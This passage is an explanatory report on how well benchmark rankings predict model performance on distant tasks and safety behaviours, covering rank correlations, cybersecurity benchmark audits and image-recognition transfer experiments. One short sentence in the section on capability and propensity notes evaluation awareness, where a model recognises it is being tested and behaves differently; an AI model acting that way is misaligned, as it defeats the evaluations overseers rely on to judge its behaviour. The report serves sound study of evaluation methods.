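# Whether benchmark rankings predict performance on distant tasks and safety behaviours

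## The question and how it is measured

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard ranks models by their score on one benchmark or their average score on several. Developers, buyers and regulators use these rankings to guess how well models will do on tasks outside the benchmark, and sometimes which models will behave safely.

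Suppose a hospital's software team wants a model to sort security alerts and pass the doubtful ones to a human. No leaderboard tests this task, so the team picks the top model from a ranking based on multiple-choice questions about computer security. Here the multiple-choice test is the source benchmark, meaning the standard test whose ranking of models serves as a forecast, and sorting alerts is the target task. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, that people often select specialised security models by their leaderboard rank.

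### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The benchmark predicts the job" can mean that scores on the two rise together over time. This is the weakest reading, and it is usually true. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that models far apart in time rank alike on almost any benchmark. For example, its data for one test, which estimates how long a task models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL of 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 of 2025, and almost any other test covering that span will rank the models in much the same order. But the hospital is choosing among a handful of current models, which are much closer together in time.

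For that choice, it needs the stronger claim that whichever of two current models does better on the questions also does better on the alerts. Scores on two tests can rise together for years even if the models available at any one time rank very differently on each.

The hospital's decision depends on a narrower assumption still, that the top-ranked model would also rank first elsewhere. A ranking can hold almost everywhere and still change at the top, where scores are close. On SecBench, one of the benchmarks in the audit, Berriche and colleagues measured 89.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 89.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and 87.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Sonnet's 95% interval runs from 87.4% to 92.0%, which includes the other two scores, so the test hardly settles which model is best on SecBench, let alone elsewhere. The ranking also depends on the test settings. When Berriche and colleagues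 gave the same questions to the same ten models with uniform settings for prompts, answer extraction and scoring, nine of the ten moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark.

### Correlation, with five models

Researchers usually summarise the agreement between two tests as a correlation. Pearson's correlation, written r, runs from -1 to +1 and measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation, written rho, is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it measures only how closely the two tests agree on the order of the models. Epoch AI prefers ranks because benchmark scores flatten out as models approach the maximum, which makes the relation between two tests curve.

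Suppose five models take a source benchmark, a target task much like it and a target task quite unlike it, with these ranks:

| Model | Source benchmark | Near target | Distant target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For n models without ties, rho is 1 - 6S/(n(n² - 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. On the near target, only B and C swap places, so S is 2 and rho is 1 - 12/120 = 0.90. On the distant target, model A drops from first on the leaderboard to third and B comes first. S is 14 there, and rho is 0.30.

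Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. Five models make ten pairs. One pair reverses on the near target and four reverse on the distant target, so tau is 0.8 for the near target and 0.2 for the distant one.

If A and B had changed places instead of B and C, rho would still be 0.90, but the source benchmark's top model would no longer rank first. A high rank correlation is therefore better evidence that models generally keep their order than that the top model stays on top.

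A high correlation can also arise by chance when the panel, the set of models over which it is computed, is small. Randomly shuffling the ranking of five models gives a rho of 0.90 or more with a chance of 1 in 24. Epoch AI's published comparison allows pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, and Epoch lists the small number of observations as a limitation.

### From a correlation to a decision

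What does r = 0.5 mean for somebody who has to pick a model? If scores on the two tests jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, in two dimensions), there is an exact answer. Draw two models at random and note the gap between them on the source benchmark and the gap on the target. The models keep their order when both gaps have the same sign. Richard Greiner's relation of 1909, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) uses to convert one correlation into the other, is

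tau = (2/π) arcsin(r)

Since tau is the share of pairs kept minus the share reversed, and the two shares add up to one, the share kept is (1 + tau)/2. So

probability that two random models keep their order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 86% at r = 0.9, 67% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.2, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.5, which many fields would regard as respectable, therefore puts one pair in three in the wrong order. Even r = 0.99 reverses about one pair in 22. This is consistent with the small changes of order that *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports between near-identical image tests correlated at that level.

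The formula uses Pearson's r, but many studies report Spearman's rho. For normal data the two are close. In large samples rho tends to (6/π) arcsin(r/2), a known result listed in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), so an r of 0.9 corresponds to a rho of 0.89 and an r of 0.5 to a rho of 0.48. The bigger worry is that the data may not be normal, because scores bunch up near a test's ceiling.

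The hospital, moreover, is not comparing two random models. It is comparing neighbours near the top of a list. Under the same assumption, if one model leads another by d standard deviations on the source benchmark, its expected lead on the target is r times d, with a standard deviation of √(2(1 - r²)) around that. The chance that the leader still leads then depends heavily on the size of the lead:

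| Correlation r | Two random models | Lead of 0.2 standard deviations | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 61% | 93% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 66% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 51% | 56% | 61% |

A narrow lead is therefore a weak predictor even when the correlation is very high. Correlations also tend to be lower when they are computed only among models with similar scores, an effect called range restriction.

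### Partial correlation

Scores on two tests may be correlated only because more capable models do better on both. Partial correlation is the correlation that remains after accounting for such a common cause, which in this field is usually general capability. The analyst uses a capability score, one number per model that summarises many capability benchmarks, to predict each model's result on both tests, then subtracts the predicted results from the actual ones. The partial correlation is the correlation, across models, between these differences on one test and those on the other.

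Suppose two tests each correlate with the capability score at 0.8. If capability were all that linked them, they would correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the observed correlation is 0.64, the partial correlation is zero, which means that once the capability score is known, a model's result on one test does not help predict its result on the other. If the observed correlation is 0.80, the partial correlation is 0.44.

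The ordinary and partial correlations are both valid, but for different purposes. A buyer with only the leaderboard can use the ordinary correlation to make a forecast, whatever its cause. To find out whether a safety test measures anything besides ability, a regulator needs the partial correlation.

### What "distant" means

People generally expect a benchmark ranking to hold better on similar tasks than on distant ones. Testing this requires deciding how distant each task is, which researchers have mostly done by judgement.

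Some studies judge how distant a task is by where its data come from. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) started from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs that was long the standard test of image recognition. They looked up the origins of twelve datasets that earlier researchers had used as targets. The labels covered dishes, birds, cars and more, but all the images came from the web, often through keyword searches on the same few sites. So they chose six targets, including eye scans and satellite pictures, whose makers had gathered the images for a practical purpose.

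Other studies judge distance by the kind of task. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2020) moves from recognising objects with many training examples, to recognising them with few, to locating objects in a picture, to estimating a property of every point in it. Studies of language models use categories chosen by experts. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 56 benchmarks a concept based on its makers' description, using four concepts for capability and seven for safety. They put both a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". Such categories allow only two distances, same and different, so they cannot show whether reasoning is closer to coding than to refusing harmful requests.

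Judgements about how distant a task is can also be wrong. Photographs of diseased cassava leaves look much more like ImageNet than microscope slides of proteins do, yet Fang and colleagues were surprised to find that ImageNet accuracy predicted performance better on the slides. A critic could add that a loose notion of distance is hard to refute, because anyone who already knows that a ranking failed on a task can call that task distant.

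Distance between datasets can also be computed. For images, Fang and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which passes two sets of pictures through a recognition network and compares the statistics of the features it extracts. By this measure, their six practical datasets were further from ImageNet than the twelve web datasets, though they caution that it is only a proxy. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) compares several such measures and concludes that none is best overall, since a different one did best for each of three source datasets. A quick trial on the target data predicted results better than any of the distances. In medical imaging, *Cats, not CAT scans* (2021) reports that the benefit of training on one dataset before another had a correlation of 0.24 with experts' ratings of the distance between them and -0.11 with a computed distance.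 Neither correlation was statistically significant.

The last two papers, however, concern transfer, which is how well a model performs on a target task after first being trained on other data. Training on a dataset first can improve performance on the target task even if models rank differently on the two. Answering the hospital's question requires measuring how rank agreement varies with the distance between tasks.

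*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It measured both the similarity of the questions and the rank correlation for 89 benchmarks and 32 language models. The similarities typically fell in a narrow band, 0.1 to 0.4, and the rank correlations were high nearly everywhere, so neither measure distinguished one subject from another. Sharing a format or family of tests mattered more than sharing a subject. For example, history questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, agreed more closely with MMLU's chemistry questions than with another history benchmark.

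Berriche and colleagues compared the similarity of the questions with the agreement of the rankings for all 253 pairs of their 23 cybersecurity tasks. Pairs with more similar questions tended to have more similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.516. Taken at face value, similarity accounts for about 27% of the variation in agreement, but they warn against treating that figure as precise because every ranking covers only ten models. The 253 pairs are also not independent, since they reuse the same 23 sets of scores. All of the tasks concern cybersecurity, so the result covers only tasks that are relatively close to one another. Even among these, two pairs of closely similar tasks ranked the models quite differently, with Kendall's tau at 0.29 and 0.24, largely because one benchmark gave partial credit where the other marked answers right or wrong.

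### Capability, propensity and tests kept apart

The hospital wants its model to tell a real attack from a false alarm and to hand over a case when in doubt. The first is a capability, something a model knows or is able to do. The second is largely a propensity, something it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in a way that matters for rankings. More capability never hurts, so it makes sense to rank models by it from worst to best, but either too much or too little of a propensity can spoil the result.

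Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, with expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10. Both choices have a lower expected value than the 50% chance of $30, although either model may be able to do the multiplication. Neither end of a ranking from most to least cautious is therefore naturally the best. The hospital, for example, would want a model that passes on some alerts but not all of them.

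*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers a set of tests for propensities, and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI among the sources that treat propensities as key to explaining and predicting behaviour. There is some evidence that such measurements carry over to other tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion, estimated each model's position from one benchmark, and could then predict its behaviour on other tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. But the experimenters had induced these tendencies, and predicting the smaller differences between models as their developers ship them is harder.

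Those other tasks were held out, meaning that the researchers had not used them to compute the estimate. A fully held-out suite is a set of tests that played no part in training, tuning or selecting the models. The hospital could make one from 300 alerts in its own records, with its staff's verdicts, provided that no developer has seen them and the team has not used them to adjust its prompts or draw up its shortlist. This is worth doing because, according to Wu and colleagues, a model exposed to one test in a family during training has probably been exposed to the others too, which would inflate the agreement between them.

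Keeping a test secret may not be enough when it measures propensities. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change how it behaves.

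## Image-recognition experiments on similar and distant tasks

Image-recognition researchers faced this question early because much of their field ranked models on ImageNet for years. The usual version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds and car types. A model names one class for each photograph in a separate test set, and its top-1 accuracy is the share it names correctly. AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped make neural networks popular again, gets 56.5%. Ten years later, good networks got more than 80%.

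The ImageNet ranking mattered because engineers used networks trained on ImageNet as the starting point for other work and chose among them by their accuracy on it, even though hardly anyone needs to sort pictures into exactly those 1,000 classes.

An image-recognition network processes a picture layer by layer. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, often a thousand or two, and the last layer uses them to pick a class. Engineers usually reuse a network in one of three ways. They can use fixed features, which means keeping everything except the last layer and training a simple new classifier to predict the new labels from the features. They can fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on the new pictures, so that the features change too. Or they can train from scratch, keeping only the architecture (the plan of layers and connections) and starting again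 from random values.

A ranking can hold in one of these settings and fail in another. Results with fixed features depend on what a network learned from ImageNet, while training from scratch tests only its design.

### Twelve collections of web photographs

The most encouraging results come from *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018), which compared 16 networks on 12 image collections. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The collections covered food, pets, aircraft, textures, and indoor and outdoor scenes, and each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained all 16 networks on ImageNet themselves, with the same settings.

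They then gave each network one overall score by converting its accuracy p on each of the 12 collections to log odds, ln(p/(1 - p)), and averaging the results. They used log odds because a gain of one percentage point removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and adds 0.70 to the log odds, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

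ImageNet accuracy correlated with this average at r = 0.99 for fixed features and 0.96 for fine-tuning. The rank correlations were almost the same, at 0.99 and 0.97. Kornblith and colleagues broadly concluded that years of competition on one dataset had not produced networks that were good only on that dataset.

### Better scores from worse features

Their fixed-feature result was very different when they used public checkpoints, which are trained networks that developers have released for download. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 collections was only 0.37, which is not statistically significant with 16 networks. NASNet-A Large had the highest ImageNet accuracy, at 82.7%, but the best features came from ResNet-152, which ranked sixth at 76.8%.

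Kornblith and colleagues traced the difference to four choices that developers had made when training some of the public networks:

- label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the right class
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- an auxiliary head, which is a second classifier attached partway through the network
- leaving out a scaling parameter in batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers

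Label smoothing and dropout are regularisers, techniques that make a model fit its training images less closely so that it does better on new ones. The auxiliary head seems to work similarly.

These settings changed a network's ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their effect on fixed features was about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 networks. The regularisers tended to raise the ImageNet score slightly while making the features much less useful for other tasks.

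This is possible because ImageNet accuracy depends only on whether the features separate ImageNet's own classes. A network can lose information about the differences between similar flowers, for example, without becoming less accurate on ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues plotted the features of ten kinds of flower and found that one family of networks separated them visibly less well under its usual settings.

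Fine-tuning removed most of the problem, presumably because further training can repair the features. But the fixed-feature correlation of 0.99 comes from 16 networks trained with one recipe. Someone choosing among published models is comparing different recipes, and the public checkpoints are closer to that choice.

Later work also found that the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and results on other tasks depends on which models are compared. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2024) reports that this correlation falls significantly when the comparison includes self-supervised models.

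### From naming objects to locating them

A self-supervised model learns from unlabelled pictures by solving a puzzle made from them, such as recognising that two altered versions of a photograph come from the same original. Researchers hope such a model will be useful for many tasks. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) points out that nobody can test it on all of them, so researchers need a stand-in, most commonly ImageNet accuracy.

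*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* tested whether ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on 40 other tasks. It compared 13 self-supervised models and one ordinary model trained with labels. All 14 used the same architecture, ResNet-50, so they differed only in how they were trained. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 59.5% to 77.2%, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations.

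Calculated from the paper's tables of scores, by the method it describes, the correlations with ImageNet accuracy are as follows:

| Target task | What was adapted | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects and scenes in 11 web collections | New classifier only | 0.93 |
| The same 11 collections | Whole network | 0.86 |
| Ten of those collections, with 20 examples per class | New classifier only | 0.83 |
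| Crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays, with 20 examples per class | New classifier only | 0.61 |
| Locating objects in a picture | Last block of the network and new layers | 0.79 |
| Locating objects in a picture | Whole network | 0.33 |
| Estimating which way each visible surface faces | New layers only | 0.43 |
| Labelling every point in a picture | Whole network | 0.19 |

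The correlation generally falls as the images and the task become less like ImageNet's. Every row covers the same 14 models, so the decline cannot be due to a change in which models were tested.

The skin lesions are the clearest case of images unlike those in ImageNet. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and results on the lesions is only about 0.05. The model MoCo-v1 had the second-lowest ImageNet accuracy, at 60.6%, but the best result on the lesions, at 53.8%. SwAV scored 75.3% on ImageNet and 47.1% on the lesions. The paper suggests that this is because lesions have texture but little structure, unlike the objects in ImageNet photographs.

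Pascal VOC, one of the 11 web collections, is also used for locating objects, which helps separate the effect of changing the task from that of changing the pictures. ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.94 with performance at identifying which objects a VOC picture contains, using fixed features, and 0.79 with performance at locating them, with most of the network fixed.

Fine-tuning the whole network for the same locating task cuts the correlation again, to 0.33. This fall is larger than the previous one, although only the method of adaptation has changed. Two models with good ImageNet scores, MoCo-v2 and InfoMin, lost more than eight points each when the whole network was fine-tuned. The experimenters used one training recipe for all 14 models, and it may have suited some of them badly, so the low correlation after fine-tuning may partly reflect the recipe.

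The lowest correlation, 0.19 for labelling every point, is also the least robust because it depends heavily on the one model trained with labels, which came first on ImageNet and second-last on this task. Without that model, the correlation among the remaining 13 is about 0.50. The ImageNet ranking is still a poor guide to performance on this task, but not as poor as a correlation of 0.19 would suggest.

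The top-ranked model changed even where the correlation was high. The model trained with labels led on ImageNet, but on the 11 web collections with fixed features, where r is 0.93, it came fifth on average. With only 20 examples per class, it was best on eight of ten collections. Whether the ImageNet leader was the best choice therefore depended on how many labelled pictures were available.

### Six datasets from outside the web

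Fang and colleagues cite three medical-imaging studies from 2019 to 2021, two of them on chest X-rays, in which newer networks with better ImageNet scores brought limited gains. Their own experiment used the six practical datasets described earlier.

They fine-tuned 19 networks on each dataset. The networks ranged from AlexNet to designs from 2022, with ImageNet accuracy from 56.5% to 83.4%. To help each network perform as well as possible, they searched over many training settings for each network on each dataset.

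The first column of figures below covers only the 14 networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%. The other two columns cover all 19 networks, and the last gives the rank correlation with the average score on the other five practical datasets.

| Dataset | r with ImageNet, 14 networks | rho with ImageNet, 19 networks | rho with the other five, 19 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
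| Eye scans | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Proteins under a microscope | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Skin lesions | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Diseased cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The ImageNet ranking is somewhat useful across all 19 networks, because the oldest and smallest do badly almost everywhere. Among the better networks, it is nearly useless on most of these datasets. VGG-13, a 2014 design that scored 71.6% on ImageNet, had the best cassava result, at 88.99%. EfficientNet B4, the ImageNet leader with 83.4%, got 88.36% on cassava.

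The gains were also small. Ten more points of ImageNet accuracy corresponded to a gain of half a point or less on four of the six datasets, about one point on the camera-trap dataset, and about three on the protein dataset.

With only 14 networks, no single correlation in that column is strong evidence. If the data are roughly normal, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.17 runs from about -0.40 to 0.64, and even 0.44 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

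The narrow range of ImageNet accuracy among the 14 networks could also weaken the correlation, but Kornblith and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 with fine-tuning over an even narrower range. They averaged over 12 datasets, which raises a correlation by cancelling out what is peculiar to each dataset. Standardising and averaging the six scores of each of the 14 networks here gives a correlation of only 0.28 with ImageNet accuracy. The 95% interval reaches up to about 0.71, still far below 0.96.

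Fang and colleagues also tested other explanations. Their datasets have between two and 28 classes, fewer than most of the 12 web collections. But when they ran their own procedure on CIFAR-10, a web collection with ten classes, they found the strong correlation that Kornblith and colleagues had reported. So neither the small number of classes nor the procedure seems to explain the different results. The two studies used training sets of similar size, and the number of parameters in a network did not predict the results either.

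Fang and colleagues were less able to rule out the training recipe, because they downloaded their networks, as a practitioner would, and the developers had used different kinds of data augmentation (altering training pictures by cropping, flipping or recolouring them). This makes their panel more like the public checkpoints than like the 16 retrained networks. Fine-tuning weakens the influence of the original recipe but may not remove it.

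#### Whether the target tasks were too easy

A ranking can also fail to predict performance on a target task because the task is too easy. If a mediocre network already gets nearly everything right, a better one has little room to improve, so their similar scores are only weak evidence about whether ImageNet progress carries over.

To check this, Fang and colleagues compared their networks with the winners of contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete for the best result on a dataset. Four of the six datasets came from these contests. If the winners did much better, then better results were possible on those datasets, but using a better ImageNet network had not achieved them.

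On the eye scans, the winning entry scored 0.936 on the contest's agreement measure, where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. It combined several networks and used extra data from an earlier contest. When Fang and colleagues gave their own networks larger images, extra data and more augmentation, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890, despite its higher ImageNet accuracy. The changes to the data helped considerably, and more augmentation alone could add about 0.03.

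The results of the cassava contest were similar. The winners reported 89.5% for EfficientNet B4 and 89.4% for MobileNet, a much smaller network. A combination of networks reached 91.3%, so there was some room to improve on the best single network, but not much.

The satellite images were too easy to show much difference between networks. Every network that scored above 60% on ImageNet scored at least 98.5% on them, and most scored above 99%. Much of the remaining variation may be noise, so the correlation of 0.05 between the two scores is weak evidence that ImageNet progress fails to carry over.

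Only about 9% of the skin-lesion pictures showed melanoma, so a network could have high accuracy while missing most of the melanomas. Fang and colleagues therefore scored how well each network ranked malignant lesions above harmless ones. The results followed the ImageNet order more closely when they scored accuracy instead. This suggests that a source benchmark may predict a convenient measure better than the one its users care about.

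#### What the other practical datasets had in common

The last column of the table suggests that the same models tend to do well across the practical tasks, even though ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on them poorly. On the camera traps, rho is 0.93 with the average of the other five datasets and 0.58 with ImageNet. On the eye scans, the figures are 0.70 and 0.30.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether a network's average score on the other five datasets adds information to ImageNet accuracy. For each dataset, they compared an equation that predicts the network's score from ImageNet accuracy alone with one that uses both predictors. Adding the average improved the prediction significantly on every dataset except the satellite images. Adding ImageNet accuracy to an equation based on the average improved the prediction significantly only for eye scans and skin lesions.

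A simple idea of distance does not easily explain this. Microscope slides, leaves and night-time pictures of animals look no more like one another than like ImageNet, yet the same networks tend to do well on all of them. This may be because the same team adapted all the networks in much the same way, so a network that responded well to their procedure would do well on all six tasks. Even so, performance on a handful of varied real tasks predicted performance on another real task better than ImageNet performance did.

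#### Models trained on captioned pictures

Fang and colleagues also tested six of OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on a very large and varied set of captioned web pictures instead of ImageNet. The largest, which used bigger images, had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the whole experiment, at 85.4%, and the best score on all six practical datasets.

Within the CLIP family, the published scores give much higher rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy than the mixed panel did:

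| Dataset | rho with ImageNet, six CLIP models |
|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 1.00 |
| Satellite images | 0.94 |
| Camera traps | 0.83 |
| Eye scans | 0.83 |
| Cassava leaves | 0.60 |
| Proteins | 0.09 |

Six models is a very small sample, and the better ones are mostly also the larger ones. But these models shared their training data, as the 16 retrained networks of Kornblith and colleagues shared theirs. Rankings seem to hold up better on other tasks within a family of models trained the same way than across families, except on the protein dataset, where the mixed panel of 14 networks had one of its higher correlations.

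### New designs without the old training

Every network so far had learned from a large collection of images before it was used on the target task. Training from scratch removes that advantage and tests whether a network design that works well on ImageNet also works well in general.

In this setting, Kornblith and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 across their 12 collections, far below the 0.96 for fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.86 for the five larger collections, but only 0.29, and not statistically significant, for the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images. All 12 contained web photographs, so the difference between the two groups reflects the amount of training data more than how unusual the images were.

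A network's design could still help on a new task when the features it had learned from ImageNet added little. ImageNet has over 12,000 pictures of cars but only ten broad classes for them, while one of the target collections classifies cars by make, model and year. On that collection, a network called Inception v4 reached 92.7% accuracy when trained from scratch and 93.3% when trained on ImageNet first and then fine-tuned. Inception v4 was the best network tested on the collection, even though ImageNet training added only 0.6 percentage points to its final accuracy.

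Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a much larger experiment. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, they drew 500 network designs at random from a broad family and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. With 500 designs, a weak or negative correlation between rankings is unlikely to be due to chance.

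The correlation with ImageNet performance ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. It was strong for museum photographs of 291 insect species, and moderate for coral reefs, skin lesions and CIFAR-100, a web collection of small pictures in 100 classes. There was no correlation for cracks in concrete, because almost every design had an error rate below 0.5%. The correlation was slightly negative for CIFAR-10, which has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-100 but in ten classes. It was strongly negative for power lines and natural scenes, where some of the best ImageNet designs performed poorly.

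The number of classes fits this order better than visual resemblance to ImageNet does. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, the insect task has 291, the natural-scene task has six and the power-line task has two. Visual resemblance fits poorly because natural scenes look more like ImageNet photographs than beetles in a museum drawer do.

To test this, Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to 100, ten, five and two randomly chosen classes and retrained all 500 designs. The ranking hardly changed with 100 classes, but with two it was practically unrelated to the ranking on the full set, even though the pictures came from the same source. Matching each target dataset to the cut-down version with the nearest number of classes raised the correlation for every dataset. Using these smaller versions together with the original raised the average correlation by a factor of 2.5.

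This seems to conflict with the strong correlation that Fang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Differences in training probably explain this. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet, and they note that Tuggener and colleagues' correlations were higher when the networks started from ImageNet training. The number of classes may matter mainly for networks trained from scratch.

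The negative correlations also may not hold for models that people use. All 500 designs were small, needing about a thirtieth of the computation of ResNet-152, and their training was basic, with only ten passes through ImageNet. Because they were sampled randomly, they also included designs that no developer would publish. The experiment is good evidence that one dataset cannot identify the best design for every task, but weaker evidence that a leading published model would do badly on the power-line task.

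### Averages and guesses about distance

Kornblith and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 between ImageNet accuracy and average performance across 12 datasets, but an engineer usually needs a model for one task. How much does averaging overstate how well the ImageNet ranking predicts performance on a single task?

Suppose that each of k datasets has correlation r with ImageNet accuracy, and that the datasets have nothing else in common. In a large panel, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the average of the k standardised scores is then

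r / √(r² + (1 - r²)/k)

If results on 12 datasets are related only through ImageNet accuracy, a correlation of 0.90 with ImageNet on each dataset gives 0.99 for the average, and 0.70 on each gives 0.96. Under the normal assumption used earlier, two networks drawn at random have a 91% chance of keeping their order when the correlation is 0.96, compared with 75% when it is 0.70. These figures illustrate the effect of averaging. They are not estimates of Kornblith and colleagues' single-dataset results, which may have more in common than their relation to ImageNet.

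For self-supervised models with fixed features, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.93 with the average score over 11 web collections, but at 0.72 with the score on the aircraft collection alone. The average would have misled anyone who needed to identify aircraft, even though the aircraft pictures also came from the web.

The order of the tasks by distance is also uncertain. The practical datasets of Fang and colleagues were on average further from ImageNet, by Fréchet inception distance, than the web-collected ones, but the web-collected aircraft images, at 183, were further away than the camera traps, cassava leaves or satellite images. Among the six practical datasets, the satellite images were the nearest to ImageNet, at 152, and had the lowest correlation with ImageNet accuracy. The proteins were the furthest, at 231, and had the second-highest correlation. Six datasets are too few to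 establish a trend, but these do not support the expectation that the correlation weakens with distance.

The evidence that rankings predict performance less well on more distant tasks is therefore strongest where the same models were tested on several kinds of task, as in the self-supervised experiment. But the amount of training data and the method of adaptation also varied between tasks in that experiment. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence still, because the models differ too.

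Finally, all of these experiments trained the models on examples from the target task before testing them. This is fair to models that need to learn new labels, but it lets models that start out weak catch up, and the scores reflect both a model's original quality and its response to the extra training. The hospital, however, may use its language model without further training. Fang and colleagues contrast their results with tests that apply unchanged image models to new pictures of familiar classes, where improvements on the original test often do carry over.

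## Experiments that keep the task and change the data

In these experiments, researchers train a model on one dataset and then test it, without further training, on another dataset with the same set of labels. They call the difference between the two datasets a distribution shift.

### A second ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make this shift as small as possible. Developers had tuned their models on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years, and many people suspected that some of the progress was specific to those pictures. Recht and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 pictures by repeating the steps ImageNet's makers had followed. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed, using the original instructions. They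 also made a new test of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10.

Accuracy fell for every model on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. These drops are larger than the sampling error of about one point either way.

But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both ImageNet tests and ResNet-152 was 21st on both. At the top, PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet-A Large rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new test, so their new order means little.

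Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. This suggests that tuning did not cause the drop, because the latest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, would then have gained least on the new pictures. Tuning could still have inflated every score by the same amount, but that would not affect the ranking.

The scores depended heavily on how the researchers selected the pictures. For each picture, they recorded the percentage of workers who agreed that it belonged to its class, and they built three new ImageNet tests with different average agreement. Models' average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test when agreement averaged 73%, 3.2 points lower at 85% and 2.1 points higher at 93%. On all three tests, models' accuracy still rose almost linearly with their accuracy on the original.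 The 11.8-point drop remains partly unexplained, because agreement averaged 71% on the original test, which should therefore have been no easier than the new test at 73%.

Recht and colleagues illustrate how scores can fall while the order holds. Suppose each model has a single level of skill, s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, a model's accuracy is

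accuracy = Φ((s - μ)/√(σ² + 1))

If σ is 1 and the average difficulty rises by 0.5, a model that scored 80% drops to 69% and one that scored 70% drops to 57%. The better model stays ahead for any μ and σ because the formula includes only one kind of skill. If one model were better at some pictures and worse at others, a new mix of pictures could reverse the order.

### Nearly straight lines

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether this regularity extends to larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to modern networks, and compared each model's accuracy on the original and shifted data. They plotted the accuracies after applying Φ⁻¹, which spreads out values near 0 and 1 much as log odds do and turns the formula above into a straight line.

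The table lists some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the straight line accounts for, and its square root is the absolute value of Pearson's r.

| Original data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-creation of the test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
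| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps | New cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

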